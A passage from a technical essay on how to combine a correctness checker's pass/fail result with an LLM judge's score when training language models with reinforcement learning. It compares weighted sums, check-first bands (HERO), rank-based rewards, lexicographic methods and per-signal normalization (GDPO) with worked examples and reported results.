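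Suppose we are choosing among three policies. Policy X has a pass rate of 0.9 and an average judge score of 0.3, policy Y has 0.3 and 0.9, and policy Z has 0.5 and 0.5. All three are Pareto optimal. With weights of w on the pass rate and 1 − w on the judge score, the weighted sum is 0.3 + 0.6w for X, 0.9 − 0.6w for Y and 0.5 for Z. Either X or Y reaches at least 0.6 at every w, so Z never has the highest sum, even if the user wants a balance.

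The objection is much weaker when the policy can mix answers at random, as a language model does when it samples. A policy that behaves like X half the time and like Y the other half averages 0.6 on both goals, which beats Z on both. Mixing two policies mixes their averages in the same proportion, because the pass rate and the average judge score are both sums over possible answers, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The reachable averages therefore form a convex set, meaning that any point on a straight line between two reachable points is also reachable.

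The same holds for longer decision problems. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that the reachable averages form a convex shape with flat sides, and that deterministic policies lie at its corners. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that if policies can be random, trying all the weights finds every Pareto-optimal policy.

A weighted sum can make a mixture optimal, but it can't single that mixture out from the others on the same flat side. The half-and-half mixture of X and Y, for example, is optimal only at w = 0.5, where X, Y and every other mixture of them are equally good. At 0.51 the best policy is pure X, and at 0.49 it is pure Y. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a user with a nonlinear preference, such as one who dislikes imbalance, may do best with a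 mixture, and that with two goals the mixture never needs more than two nonrandom policies.

In the voting question, if the policy can write B, then B is the best answer at any w_c above about 0.048, and the inversion between A and C affects only the path of training. If the policy can't yet produce B, it has to choose between A and C. At w_c = 0.35, C earns 0.6175 and A earns 0.61, so the optimal policy always writes C and never passes. Raising w_c by 0.01, to 0.36, gives A 0.616 and C 0.608, so the optimal policy always writes A and always passes.

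The change is usually more gradual over a whole training set, because each prompt switches at its own threshold, determined by how much higher the judge scores the best failed answer than the best passed one. Prompts that share a rubric and a typical error still tend to switch together.

The optional penalty for drifting from the reference model smooths the jump as well. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. If A and C start out equally likely and β is 0.1, moving w_c from 0.35 to 0.36 raises the pass rate only from 48% to 52%, and moving it from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the pass rate from 8% to 90%. If β is 0.001, moving w_c from 0.35 to 0.36 raises the pass rate from under 1% to over 99%. A trainer who wants an intermediate pass rate therefore has to tune the penalty along with the weights.

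## Check-first ordering: every pass ranks above every fail

With a weighted sum, the trainer has to find a weight at which a wrong answer with a good method can't outscore a right answer. Check-first ordering always ranks passes above fails and uses the judge's score only to rank answers within each group.

In the voting example, C has an excellent write-up but a wrong number, so it can never earn more than A. The judge still ranks B above A, which the check alone can't do, and C above D, which a gate can't do. Like a weighted sum, check-first ordering still gives the policy a training signal when a whole group fails.

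The ordering also limits the harm a bad judge can do. Tao and colleagues used a reward model as the judge and measured how well it separated passes from fails in the groups from one training step. They scored each group from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every pass outscored every fail and 0.5 is no better than chance. The reward model got 0.9 or more in 56.8% of groups, but 13.7% of groups fell between 0.4 and 0.6. Some of those apparent mistakes may be the checker's, since it also rejects correct answers. Check-first ordering ranks a wrongly rejected answer below every pass, so C still ranks below A even if it failed only because it reported percentage points.

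### Separate bands for passes and fails

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO (short for Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), reserves one band of rewards for fails and another for passes:

1. The checker splits the group into passes and fails.
2. Within each set, the trainer rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the rescaled score u.
3. A failed answer earns −α + 2α·u.
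4. A passed answer earns (1 − β) + 2β·u.

Failing answers get a reward between −α and α, and passing answers get one between 1 − β and 1 + β. The check alone would give 0 or 1, so α and β set how far the judge's score can move the reward from those values.

With α = β = 0.1, A, the lower-scoring pass, gets a reward of 0.9, and B, the other pass, gets 1.1. C, the higher-scoring fail, gets 0.1, and D, the other fail, gets −0.1. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.51, so the advantages for A, B, C and D are about +0.78, +1.18, −0.78 and −1.18.

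The bands stay apart only if the top of the lower band, α, is below the bottom of the upper band, 1 − β, so α + β must be less than 1. The paper allows α and β to be as high as 1, which doesn't guarantee this. With both at 0.6, C would earn 0.6 and A would earn 0.4, so a fail would outrank a pass. In training, Tao and colleagues set both to 0.05 or 0.1, well inside the limit, and report higher average accuracy than with either signal alone.

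Because scores are rescaled within the group, A and B would still earn 0.9 and 1.1 if the judge had scored them 0.40 and 0.41. So when the passing answers are nearly identical, random error in the judge's scores can spread their rewards across the whole band. A set with only one answer has no spread, so a lone pass earns 0.9 even if the judge gives it a perfect score.

HERO also multiplies every reward in a group by a common weight, which is larger for prompts where the reward model's scores vary more. Tao and colleagues report that this weight raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on easily checked problems and from 69.4% to 73.2% on hard-to-check ones. The gain is puzzling because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any factor that the whole group shares. The weight can affect training only if the trainer skips that division; otherwise the difference is probably due to chance.

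### A weighted sum can give the same order

If the trainer skips the rescaling and uses the judge's score j directly, the bands become fixed. At α = β = 0.1, a fail earns −0.1 + 0.2j and a pass earns 0.9 + 0.2j. The two formulas differ by exactly 1 at every j, so one line covers both:

r = c + 0.2j − 0.1

The constant has no effect in GRPO, so the reward is equivalent to a weighted sum with weights in the ratio 5 to 1, or about 0.83 on the check and 0.17 on the judge.

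When the judge's scores run from 0 to 1, a check weight larger than the judge's weight is enough for a check-first order. For any other range of scores, the condition becomes

w_c > w_j × (highest score − lowest score)

With scores from 0 to 1, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 satisfy this condition and give the four answers advantages of +0.77, +1.17, −0.67 and −1.27, close to HERO's. The ordering also depends on the range of the scores. When Tao and colleagues trained on the reward model alone, its average score passed 40 in one run. With scores that large, weights of 0.9 on the check and 0.1 on the score would not guarantee that every pass ranks above every fail.

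Unlike a fixed weighted sum, HERO's bands adapt to the scores in each group. They also let the judge have more influence among the fails than among the passes, or the reverse, because α and β can differ.

### Sorting the answers

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, discard the judge's scores and keep only an order. For each group of eight answers:

1. The checker marks each answer pass or fail.
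2. A ranking model reads four answers at a time and orders them by quality.
3. The trainer puts each passing answer into a length bin 2,048 tokens wide. All the fails go into one last bin.
4. The trainer sorts the group by check result, then by length bin, then by the ranking model's order.
5. A formula converts each answer's rank into a reward.

Length comes before quality because reward models tend to favor long answers. But this means that if A took 1,500 tokens and B took 2,500, A would rank above B, even though B is the sound analysis. In the tests, removing the length step left average accuracy about the same (47.2% against 47.1%) and lengthened the average answer from 6,013 tokens to 6,317. Removing the correctness step cut accuracy to 45.7%.

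For the last step, Niu and colleagues tried two formulas. Let k be an answer's rank, with 1 the best, and let K be the last rank. The first formula adds a small bonus to the check result:

r = c + 0.1 · tanh(K/k − 1)

The tanh function levels off at 1, so the bonus never reaches 0.1. The second formula ignores the check result once the sorting is done and spaces the rewards evenly from 1 down to 0:

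r = (K − k) / (K − 1)

If A and B fall in the same length bin and the ranking model agrees with the judge, the four answers get the following advantages.

| Rule | A (pass) | B (pass) | C (fail) | D (fail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| HERO's bands, α = β = 0.1 | +0.78 | +1.18 | −0.78 | −1.18 |
| Fixed bands of the same width | +0.89 | +1.09 | −0.85 | −1.14 |
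| Check plus rank bonus | +0.98 | +1.02 | −0.97 | −1.03 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | +0.45 | +1.34 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

All four check-first rules produce the same order, but evenly spaced ranks put A no further from C than from B, so they lose the information that the step from fail to pass matters more than the other steps. *GOPO* (2026), a method for tasks without a checker, also spaces advantages evenly, from 2 down to −2. If it were applied to a sorted group of 16 in which 15 answers pass, the lowest-ranked pass would get −1.73, nearly as strong a push down as the −2 for the only fail. With the check alone, every pass would get +0.26 and the fail −3.87.

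Niu and colleagues' results mostly favor keeping the gap. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the rank bonus scored 65.9% on math and 64.8% on logic puzzles, compared with 64.1% and 61.9% for evenly spaced ranks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two formulas tied on math, and the bonus scored higher on logic, 24.8% to 18.8%.

Training can still lower the probability of a pass that outranks every fail. In the group of 16, HERO's bands with α = β = 0.1 would give the lowest pass an advantage of about −0.11 if the passes were spread evenly over their band. Niu and colleagues limit this by clipping advantages to at least −0.001 for passing answers and at most +0.001 for failing ones. When every answer fails, the update lowers the probability of the worst ones and barely raises that of the best.

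It isn't clear how much the ranking model contributes. In one experiment, Niu and colleagues kept passes above fails but shuffled the order within each set. Average accuracy on four math tests was 36.3% for ordinary GRPO, 37.5% with the shuffled order and 38.0% with the ranking model, so about two thirds of the gain came without the ranking model's ordering. They attribute this to putting correctness first, but GRPO with the check alone already puts every pass above every fail. The clipping is a likelier cause, if the difference isn't chance. The method's advantage disappeared with 16 answers per prompt, when it and ordinary GRPO both averaged 55.4% on eight math tests. Answers in larger groups less often all pass or all fail, so the check alone gives a signal more often.

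### Ordering answers is different from ordering policies

All of these rules compare answers to the same prompt. They don't guarantee that training will put the pass rate first and improve the judge's score only when that doesn't lower the pass rate.

With the fixed bands, a pass earns 0.9 + 0.2j and a fail earns −0.1 + 0.2j. Suppose a careful policy passes 80% of the time but always gets a judge score of 0, while a polished policy passes 70% of the time and always gets a judge score of 1.

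- Careful: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.70
- Polished: 0.7 × 1.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.80

The polished policy has the higher average reward despite its lower pass rate. For any policy, the average under these bands is

pass rate + 0.2 × average judge's score − 0.1

so a full point of judge's score is worth 20 percentage points of pass rate. Halving the bands' width halves that price to 10 points, at which the two policies tie.

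On a single prompt, the conflict disappears if the policy can produce any answer, because the answer with the highest reward is always a pass. The conflict remains when the policy can't fully control whether it passes, or when one habit affects many prompts. For example, a model that learns to attempt more ambitious research designs might score higher on method but also write buggy code more often.

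Narrow enough bands can solve the problem if the policies being compared differ in pass rate by some minimum amount. When the gap is 10 percentage points, any band less than 0.1 wide ranks the policy with the higher pass rate first. But training can change a pass rate by arbitrarily small amounts, so no single width works for every comparison.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions under which the average of a single number can represent a set of preferences. One of them, continuity, requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some random mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

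Strict priority for the pass rate violates this condition. Suppose X passes 80% of the time with an average judge's score of 1, Y passes 80% with 0.5, and Z passes 60% with 1. X ranks above Y, and Y ranks above Z. No mixture of X and Z ties with Y, because X alone ranks above Y and adding any Z drops the pass rate below 80%, which puts the mixture below Y. Under the fixed bands, some mixture always ties. Here the bands give X, Y and Z averages of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so an even mixture of X and Z ties with Y while passing only 70% of the time.

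In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) build on an older result that preferences without continuity correspond to lists of numbers compared in order, like words in a dictionary. They identify a condition under which a two-number reward can represent a preference that no single-number reward can.

### Putting the pass rate first for the whole policy

Lexicographic reinforcement learning keeps the signals separate and ranks policies instead of answers. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition for any number of rewards. With the pass rate first and the judge's score second, it comes to this:

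1. Find the highest pass rate that any policy can reach.
2. Keep only the policies within a small tolerance of it.
3. Among those, choose the one with the highest average judge's score.

One of their algorithms does this by adjusting the policy's parameters directly. It raises the pass rate until it levels off at some value p, and then it maximizes

average judge's score + λ · (pass rate − p + τ)

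Here τ is the tolerance. The multiplier λ grows when the pass rate is below p − τ and shrinks toward 0 when it is above. If p is 0.80 and τ is 0.02, the floor is 0.78. The polished policy passes only 0.70 of the time, so λ keeps growing until the penalty for lost passes outweighs the gain in judge score. Both stages can run at once, with a slower learning rate for the judge's score. Each update then uses a weighted sum of the two objectives, but the algorithm finds the weight during training.

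The tolerance τ is there for two reasons. First, the method for finding λ relies on some policy satisfying the constraint with room to spare, and with τ at 0, only policies at exactly the maximum pass rate would satisfy it. Second, the tolerance allows for estimation error. Another family of algorithms in the paper estimates how much of each reward every action will bring, and discards actions that fall more than τ short of the best on the first reward. If two actions are equally good on that reward but their estimates differ slightly, an algorithm with no tolerance would discard one of them, and the second reward would have no influence on the choice. The same thing can happen if τ shrinks faster than the estimates settle, so Skalse and colleagues suggest shrinking it very slowly.

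A language model's pass rate is an estimate too. On 800 independent answers, a true rate of 80% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a much smaller tolerance would mostly respond to noise. A large tolerance allows real drops in the pass rate. The proof that the action-based algorithms find the right policy assumes that the tolerance τ is smaller than the smallest gap between any two actions' values, but a trainer generally can't know that gap in advance.

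Skalse and colleagues tested the algorithms in small simulated environments, with safety as the first objective and reward as the second. In a grid with dangerous squares, one version was the safest method but earned no reward. In a driving task, no method had fewer collisions than random driving, but the lexicographic versions still improved on the second objective. The equivalent for a language model would be learning from the judge on prompts where it can't yet pass the checker.

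A trainer often needs only a high enough pass rate, not the highest possible one. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) studies a form in which improvements to the first objective stop counting above a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 75%, the careful policy beats the polished one. If it is 70%, both meet it, and the polished policy wins on the judge's score. A threshold is an absolute level, while a tolerance is a distance from the best achievable result. The paper's example contrasts having to arrive within 30 minutes with being willing to take 20% longer than the fastest route.

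Tercan and Prabhu show that a standard threshold algorithm that learns the value of each action can fail when the first objective gives a reward only at the end, as a check on a final answer does. The algorithm discounts later rewards, so every action before the last appears to fall short of the threshold, and the agent ignores the second objective.

Their alternative uses gradients, the directions in which a small change to the policy improves each objective. Below the threshold, the method follows the first objective's gradient. Above the threshold, it follows the second objective's gradient but adjusts the direction whenever it would reduce the first objective. The learned policies succeeded at least 90% of the time in 7 of 10 runs on one maze task and 4 of 10 on another, so the method isn't yet reliable even on small problems.

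*SPA* (2025) applies lexicographic ordering to language models, with harmlessness first and helpfulness second. It requires harmlessness to reach an "optimal or acceptable threshold" but considers it infeasible to optimize harmlessness fully before turning to helpfulness. It instead approximates this priority through the preference pairs it uses for fine-tuning, which again order answers.

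## Which signal the policy improves first

Under the bands in the last section, a full point of the judge's score was worth 20 percentage points of pass rate. Every rule for combining the two signals sets an exchange rate like this, and under a gate the rate changes as the policy improves.

### What a small gain is worth under each rule

In floor-and-slope notation, a policy's average reward on a prompt is

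p · (f1 + s1·J1) + (1 − p) · (f0 + s0·J0)

where p is the pass rate, J1 is the average judge's score among passing answers, and J0 is the average among failing ones. Two small changes give the exchange rate:

1. Raise the pass rate and hold J1 and J0 fixed. Some answers swap the average failing reward for the average passing reward, so the gain per unit of pass rate is (f1 + s1·J1) − (f0 + s0·J0).
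2. Raise every answer's judge score by the same amount and hold p fixed. Passing answers gain s1 per unit and failing answers gain s0, so the gain is p·s1 + (1 − p)·s0.

Here are the values when passing and failing answers both average 0.5 from the judge.

| Rule | Pass rate | Judge's score at p = 10% | Judge's score at p = 50% | Judge's score at p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, c·j | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
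| Conditional bonus, c·(1 + j) | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Weighted sum, 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum, 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fixed bands, ±0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Only comparisons within a row matter.

Under the gate, if the judge gives passing answers 0.5 on average and the policy passes 10% of the time, adding 0.1 to the judge's score raises the average reward by 0.01, while adding 10 points to the pass rate raises it by 0.05. At a 90% pass rate, the same gain in the judge's score raises the reward by 0.09, nearly twice as much as the gain in pass rate. The two gains are equal when the pass rate p equals J1, the judge's average score on passing answers. With a strict judge that gives passing answers 0.2 on average, improving quality therefore raises the reward more than improving correctness once the pass rate exceeds 20%, which may surprise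 a trainer who chose a gate to put correctness first. The conditional bonus avoids this as long as λ is at most 1, because a gain in pass rate then always raises the reward more than an equal gain in the judge's score.

A weighted sum trades passing the check against the judge's score at a fixed rate, but the share of the judge's reward that comes from failing answers grows as the pass rate falls. At a 10% pass rate, nine tenths of the reward for better judge scores comes from answers that fail the check. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) calls this a "gradient leak" and recommends a gate, or using the judge only to break ties among passing outputs.

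A weighted sum rewards passing by more than the checker's weight if the judge tends to score correct answers higher. If the two signals have equal weights and the judge's scores average 0.7 for passing answers and 0.3 for failing ones, a passing answer earns 0.7 more reward than a failing one on average, with 0.5 from the checker and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from the judge.

These values describe the average reward, and GRPO's rescaling can override them. When every answer in a group passes, the judge's scores alone determine the update, no matter how narrow the bands are.

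### The easier signal moves faster

The exchange rate measures how much a gain is worth, but the policy's progress also depends on how hard the gain is to get. In the voting rubric, stating the assumptions, giving a standard error and using the right units are worth 7 of the 20 points. A policy that omits all three could learn to add them in a few sentences and raise its judge's score by 0.35. That gain is worth as much as 35 percentage points of pass rate under equal weights, and 7 under either the ±0.1 bands or a gate at a 10% pass rate.

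The difference in difficulty affects the result twice. Suppose a training step aimed only at the pass rate would raise it by 1 point, and a step of the same size aimed only at the judge's score would raise that score by 3 points. With equal weights, the combined update moves three times as far in the direction that improves the judge's score as in the direction that improves the pass rate. The same amount of movement also raises the judge's score three times as much as it raises the pass rate. If the two directions are unrelated, the judge's score therefore rises nine times as fast as the pass rate.

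The pass rate can even fall if the step aimed at the judge's score also lowers it, perhaps because longer explanations leave less room for checking the code. If that step lowers the pass rate by 0.4 points, a combined update with equal weights lowers the pass rate slightly while the judge's score climbs. Halving the judge's weight makes both rise, but the judge's score still rises about eight times as fast. With a weight of 1 on the checker and 0.2 on the judge, which is the exchange rate of the ±0.1 bands, the pass rate rises a little faster than the judge's score.

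According to *Focal Reward* (2026), policies trained on rubrics meet easy criteria such as fluency and format early, but take longer to meet harder ones, such as subtle trade-offs. *COPO* (2025) describes a policy that learns the required format quickly and neglects whether its reasoning is right. It adds that training can then collapse, because all the answers in a group start to earn the same reward. This would require their correctness scores to match too, which is most likely on hard prompts where every answer fails.

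Once a signal reaches its maximum, it no longer guides the policy's training. A prompted judge may give nearly every answer the same score, so Han and colleagues prefer a reward model trained to compare good and damaged reasoning for the same problem.

How well the policy does on the first signal also depends on whether it can learn the second. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewarded programs for passing tests and for running fast. Most of the original tests ran too briefly to separate fast programs from slow ones. With these tests, the speed reward raised the share of programs that were both correct and at least as fast as the median human solution by at most 5%, and correctness alone changed by between −1% and +3%. After they built larger tests and a steadier timing system, the simple speed reward raised this share by 15%, but correctness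 fell by 2–4%. Their best configurations kept correctness stable, after many changes to the tests, the reward and the training method.

### Correctness against a length limit

The most detailed experiments on this question are in *GDPO*, by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA. They trained three models on competition math for 500 steps with two pass/fail rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They compared GRPO with their variant, GDPO, which standardizes each reward within the group before adding the two.

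The length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward because any model can stop writing earlier. With equal weights, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept improving under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

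Accuracy fell most on AIME, a hard high-school math competition where the untrained models usually wrote long solutions. A 4-billion-parameter model went from 63.7% correct to 54.6% with GRPO and 56.9% with GDPO. Its share of over-long answers fell from 71.3% to 2.5% with GRPO and 0.1% with GDPO. On easier tests the models lost much less accuracy, or none.

Liu and colleagues then tried to make correctness the priority again in a 7-billion-parameter model. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. In a second set of runs, they gave the length reward only for correct answers, which makes the reward a conditional bonus, c · (1 + λ · short), where λ is the length weight. Each cell below gives AIME accuracy, then the share of answers over the limit. Before training, the model scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its answers over the limit.

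| Length weight | GRPO, all answers | GDPO, all answers | GRPO, correct only | GDPO, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

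When every short answer earned the length reward, halving that reward's weight barely changed the share of over-long answers, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised the share. GRPO's accuracy rose by about a point with each cut in the weight, but none of these eight runs matched the untrained model's accuracy.

Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct had a much larger effect. At a weight of 1, GDPO's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and its share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, with 29.2% of its answers over-long. Early in training, correctness dipped only slightly before recovering. With this change, lowering the weight loosened the length limit more predictably, though for GDPO on AIME nearly all of the change came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75.

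The exchange rates alone don't explain the difference. For a policy that passes 55% of the time, rewarding shortness only on correct answers reduces its value to 0.55 times its weight, roughly the same as halving the weight. The larger effect probably comes from hard problems, where the model might, for example, succeed 40% of the time with a long answer and 10% of the time with a short one.

- If every short answer earns the length weight w, a long answer averages 0.4 and a short one 0.1 + w. The short answer wins at any w above 0.3, so weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 all favor it, and 0.25 doesn't.
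- If only correct answers earn it, the short answer averages 0.1 · (1 + w), which is at most 0.2 for weights up to 1. The long answer wins at every weight in the table.

On an easy problem, where a long answer is right 95% of the time and a short one 90%, the short answer has the higher expected reward at all four weights under both rules. Conditioning the length reward therefore allows long answers mainly on problems that need them. The same arithmetic applies to any rewarded quality that comes with some loss of accuracy, including a high score from a judge.

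The accuracy gains are small for a test as short as AIME, which has 30 problems a year, so 4.6 points is a little over one problem. The conditioned reward at a weight of 1 raised GDPO's average accuracy over five math tests by 1.6 points, from 68.8% to 70.4%, but accuracy on one of the five fell slightly. The changes in length are too large to be noise.

In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues also added a reward for programs that run without errors. This reward is easier to earn than passing the tests, because a program that doesn't crash can still give wrong output. With GDPO, the share of programs with errors fell on all four test sets, from 13.2% to 2.5% on one of them, while the share of tests passed fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points. With GRPO, errors fell by similar amounts, but the share of tests passed rose on three of the four sets.

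These experiments don't use a judge. A program measures length exactly, and once an answer is short enough, it gets no extra credit for being shorter. A judge's score is noisier, has many levels, and may rise or fall with correctness depending on the rubric.

### A replication with a judge

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) ran a closer test at Cohere, training a 30-billion-parameter model on math with three rewards: a correctness check, a judge's score and a length score that falls smoothly as answers get longer. The judge, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, didn't see the reference answer. It graded whether the reasoning was valid, the answer was independently checked, the key idea was clear and the path was efficient, and its score was the average of the four grades.

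They trained with GDPO at three weights on correctness, keeping the other two weights at 1. They also trained with a gated reward, c · (1 + judge + length) / 3. Here are the pass rates and four of the other scores, averaged over three sets of competition problems.

| Training | Pass rate | Valid reasoning | Verification | Efficiency | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 0.755 | 0.650 | 0.643 | 0.785 |
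| GDPO, correctness weight 1 | 55.9% | 0.605 | 0.424 | 0.776 | 0.886 |
| GDPO, correctness weight 5 | 60.7% | 0.664 | 0.501 | 0.754 | 0.862 |
| GDPO, correctness weight 25 | 70.0% | 0.758 | 0.600 | 0.693 | 0.810 |
| Gated reward | 73.4% | 0.787 | 0.655 | 0.686 | 0.799 |

With equal weights, the average answer shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200 and the pass rate fell by 15 points. The judge's grade for efficiency rose, but its grades for valid reasoning and verification fell, and its overall score dropped from 0.719 to 0.640. Even with a weight of 25 on correctness, the pass rate ended slightly below where it started. Of the four rewards, only the gated one raised both the pass rate and the judge's overall score.

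This supports Liu and colleagues' result, but it doesn't isolate the judge's effect. The length score was present in all four runs and probably caused most of the damage. The gated run also merged its signals before normalizing, while GDPO normalized them separately, so the gate wasn't the only difference. Each run used one training seed, and the model and training data are proprietary.

The judge's effect is easier to see in models that Jang and colleagues trained to specialize in one criterion each. Training for valid reasoning raised that grade from 0.755 to 0.812 and the pass rate from 71.1% to about 75%. Training for verification raised its grade more, from 0.650 to 0.790, and the pass rate rose to 74.3%. Training for efficiency raised its grade just as much, from 0.643 to 0.783, but the pass rate fell to about 63%. Training for clarity did not meaningfully improve clarity. So training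 on a criterion that is easy to improve doesn't necessarily lower the pass rate, but training for efficiency did in this test. When a trainer combines the four grades into one score, the policy can raise that score by improving whichever grade responds fastest.

In early specialist runs, models trained on the judge's grades were also better teachers of correct answers than the model trained only on the check. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the judge's more frequent feedback.

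### Raising the pass rate before adding the judge

A gated judge's score is of little use when few answers pass, so a trainer can raise the pass rate first and add the judge later. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a method from Baidu, does this in two stages. In the first, if fewer than half of eight answers to a prompt pass, the prompt gets a list of sub-questions with checkable answers. The policy gets partial credit for each sub-question it answers correctly, as long as it also answered the earlier ones correctly. In the second, a judge labels the steps of correct solutions as useful, mechanical, redundant, backtracking or wrong, and the reward depends on the mix of labels. Wrong solutions get a reward of 0.

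With an 8-billion-parameter model and one of the two training sets, average accuracy was 55.8% after ordinary GRPO, 65.9% after the first stage and 66.4% after the second. The second stage also raised the share of useful steps from 60.7% to 64.5% and cut the average solution length from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens. On the other training set, accuracy was 53.6% after GRPO, 62.4% after the first stage and 64.8% after the second. The gains came in the order expected from the exchange rates, but the trainers also chose that order. They argue that mixing both rewards from the start would weaken the gate because too few answers would be correct for the judge to compare, but the main comparison doesn't include a run that mixes them from the start.

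Jang and colleagues warn that a strict order can also leave later criteria with too little training, especially early on. Their own method checks each answer against a list of criteria in order (correctness, valid reasoning, verification, efficiency, length) and has the policy imitate the specialist for the first one the answer fails, so an answer reaches a later specialist only after it meets every earlier criterion. With four specialists, the pass rate rose from 71.1% to 74.8% and the grade for valid reasoning from 0.755 to 0.805, but verification and efficiency ended slightly below where they started. When they assigned specialists at random instead, efficiency and length improved, but the pass rate fell below the starting model's.

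## What happens when the two scores have different scales

The exchange rates so far are for a checker and a judge that both score from 0 to 1. Suppose instead that the judge in the voting example grades from 0 to 10, and the trainer adds the raw grade to the check result. A earns 1 + 4 = 5, B earns 10, C earns 9.5 and D earns 2. The mean is 6.625 and the standard deviation is 3.30, which gives the second row of this table.

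| Rule | A (pass) | B (pass) | C (fail) | D (fail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, judge from 0 to 1 | +0.46 | +1.26 | −0.26 | −1.46 |
| Plain sum, judge from 0 to 10 | −0.49 | +1.02 | +0.87 | −1.40 |
| Each signal standardized, then added, either scale | +0.34 | +1.90 | +0.05 | −2.29 |

On the 0 to 10 scale, the update makes answer A less likely even though it passed, and answer C more likely even though it failed. The answers and the judge's relative ratings of them are unchanged, so the difference comes from the scale alone.

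### Influence is weight times spread

GRPO responds only to differences within the group. If z_c and z_j are the check result and the judge's score after standardizing each within the group, and σ_c and σ_j are their standard deviations, then

advantage = (w_c · σ_c · z_c + w_j · σ_j · z_j) / (standard deviation of the combined reward)

Each signal therefore influences the update in proportion to its weight times its spread within the group. In the voting group, the check's spread is 0.5, while the judge's is 0.32 on the short scale and 3.2 on the long one. With equal weights, the check has about 1.6 times the judge's influence on the short scale, and the judge has 6.4 times the check's on the long one.

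Two signals can have different spreads even when they are given the same range, as the Qwen team did by mapping pass and fail to 25 and 0. For example, if a lenient judge scores from 0 to 1 but puts every answer between 0.8 and 0.9, its standard deviation is at most 0.05. That is a tenth of the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 check when half the answers in the group pass.

The check's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that pass, so it falls from 0.5 when half pass to 0.33 when one in eight passes. A fixed pair of weights therefore balances the check and the judge differently on easy and hard prompts, and that balance shifts as the policy improves.

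Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, measured how large this effect can be. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math without reference answers, using two rewards. One is the share of the group's answers that reach the same result, which lies between 0 and 1. The other is the model's confidence in its own tokens, a reward whose scale depends on the vocabulary. In one run they standardized the sum of the two rewards, and in the other they standardized each reward before adding them.

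They also split the training loss at every step into one part per reward and compared how hard each part pushed on the token probabilities. Both parts backpropagate from those probabilities to the model's parameters in the same way, so the ratio should roughly carry over to the parameters. When they standardized only the sum, the confidence reward pushed 10 to 20 times as hard as the agreement reward throughout training. Standardizing each reward first made the two pushes similar in size.

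Accuracy on grade-school math peaked at 69.4% with the summed reward and 73.0% with separate standardization. By step 280, it had fallen to 46.5% with the summed reward and 67.2% with separate standardization. These are single runs, and the reward that dominated the sum, confidence, is an unusually bad one to optimize, since a model trained on it alone in the same work ended up writing short, useless templates. A rubric judge that dominated by a factor of ten would probably do less damage, but it would dominate for the same arithmetic reason.

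### Decoupled normalization

The method that Liu and colleagues call GDPO fixes the scale problem by changing the order of operations, which is called decoupled normalization:

1. Standardize the check results within the group, so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Do the same to the judge's scores.
3. Multiply each standardized signal by its weight and add them.
4. Collect these sums from every prompt in the training batch and divide them all by their common standard deviation.

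In the voting group, A's standardized check result of +1.00 and standardized judge's score of −0.66 add up to 0.34. B gets 1.00 + 0.90 = 1.90, C gets −1.00 + 1.05 = 0.05 and D gets −1.00 − 1.29 = −2.29. Multiplying the judge's scores by ten also multiplies their spread by ten, so the totals are the same on either scale.

Step 4 keeps the size of the update from growing as the trainer adds more rewards. Liu and colleagues found that some runs failed to converge without it.

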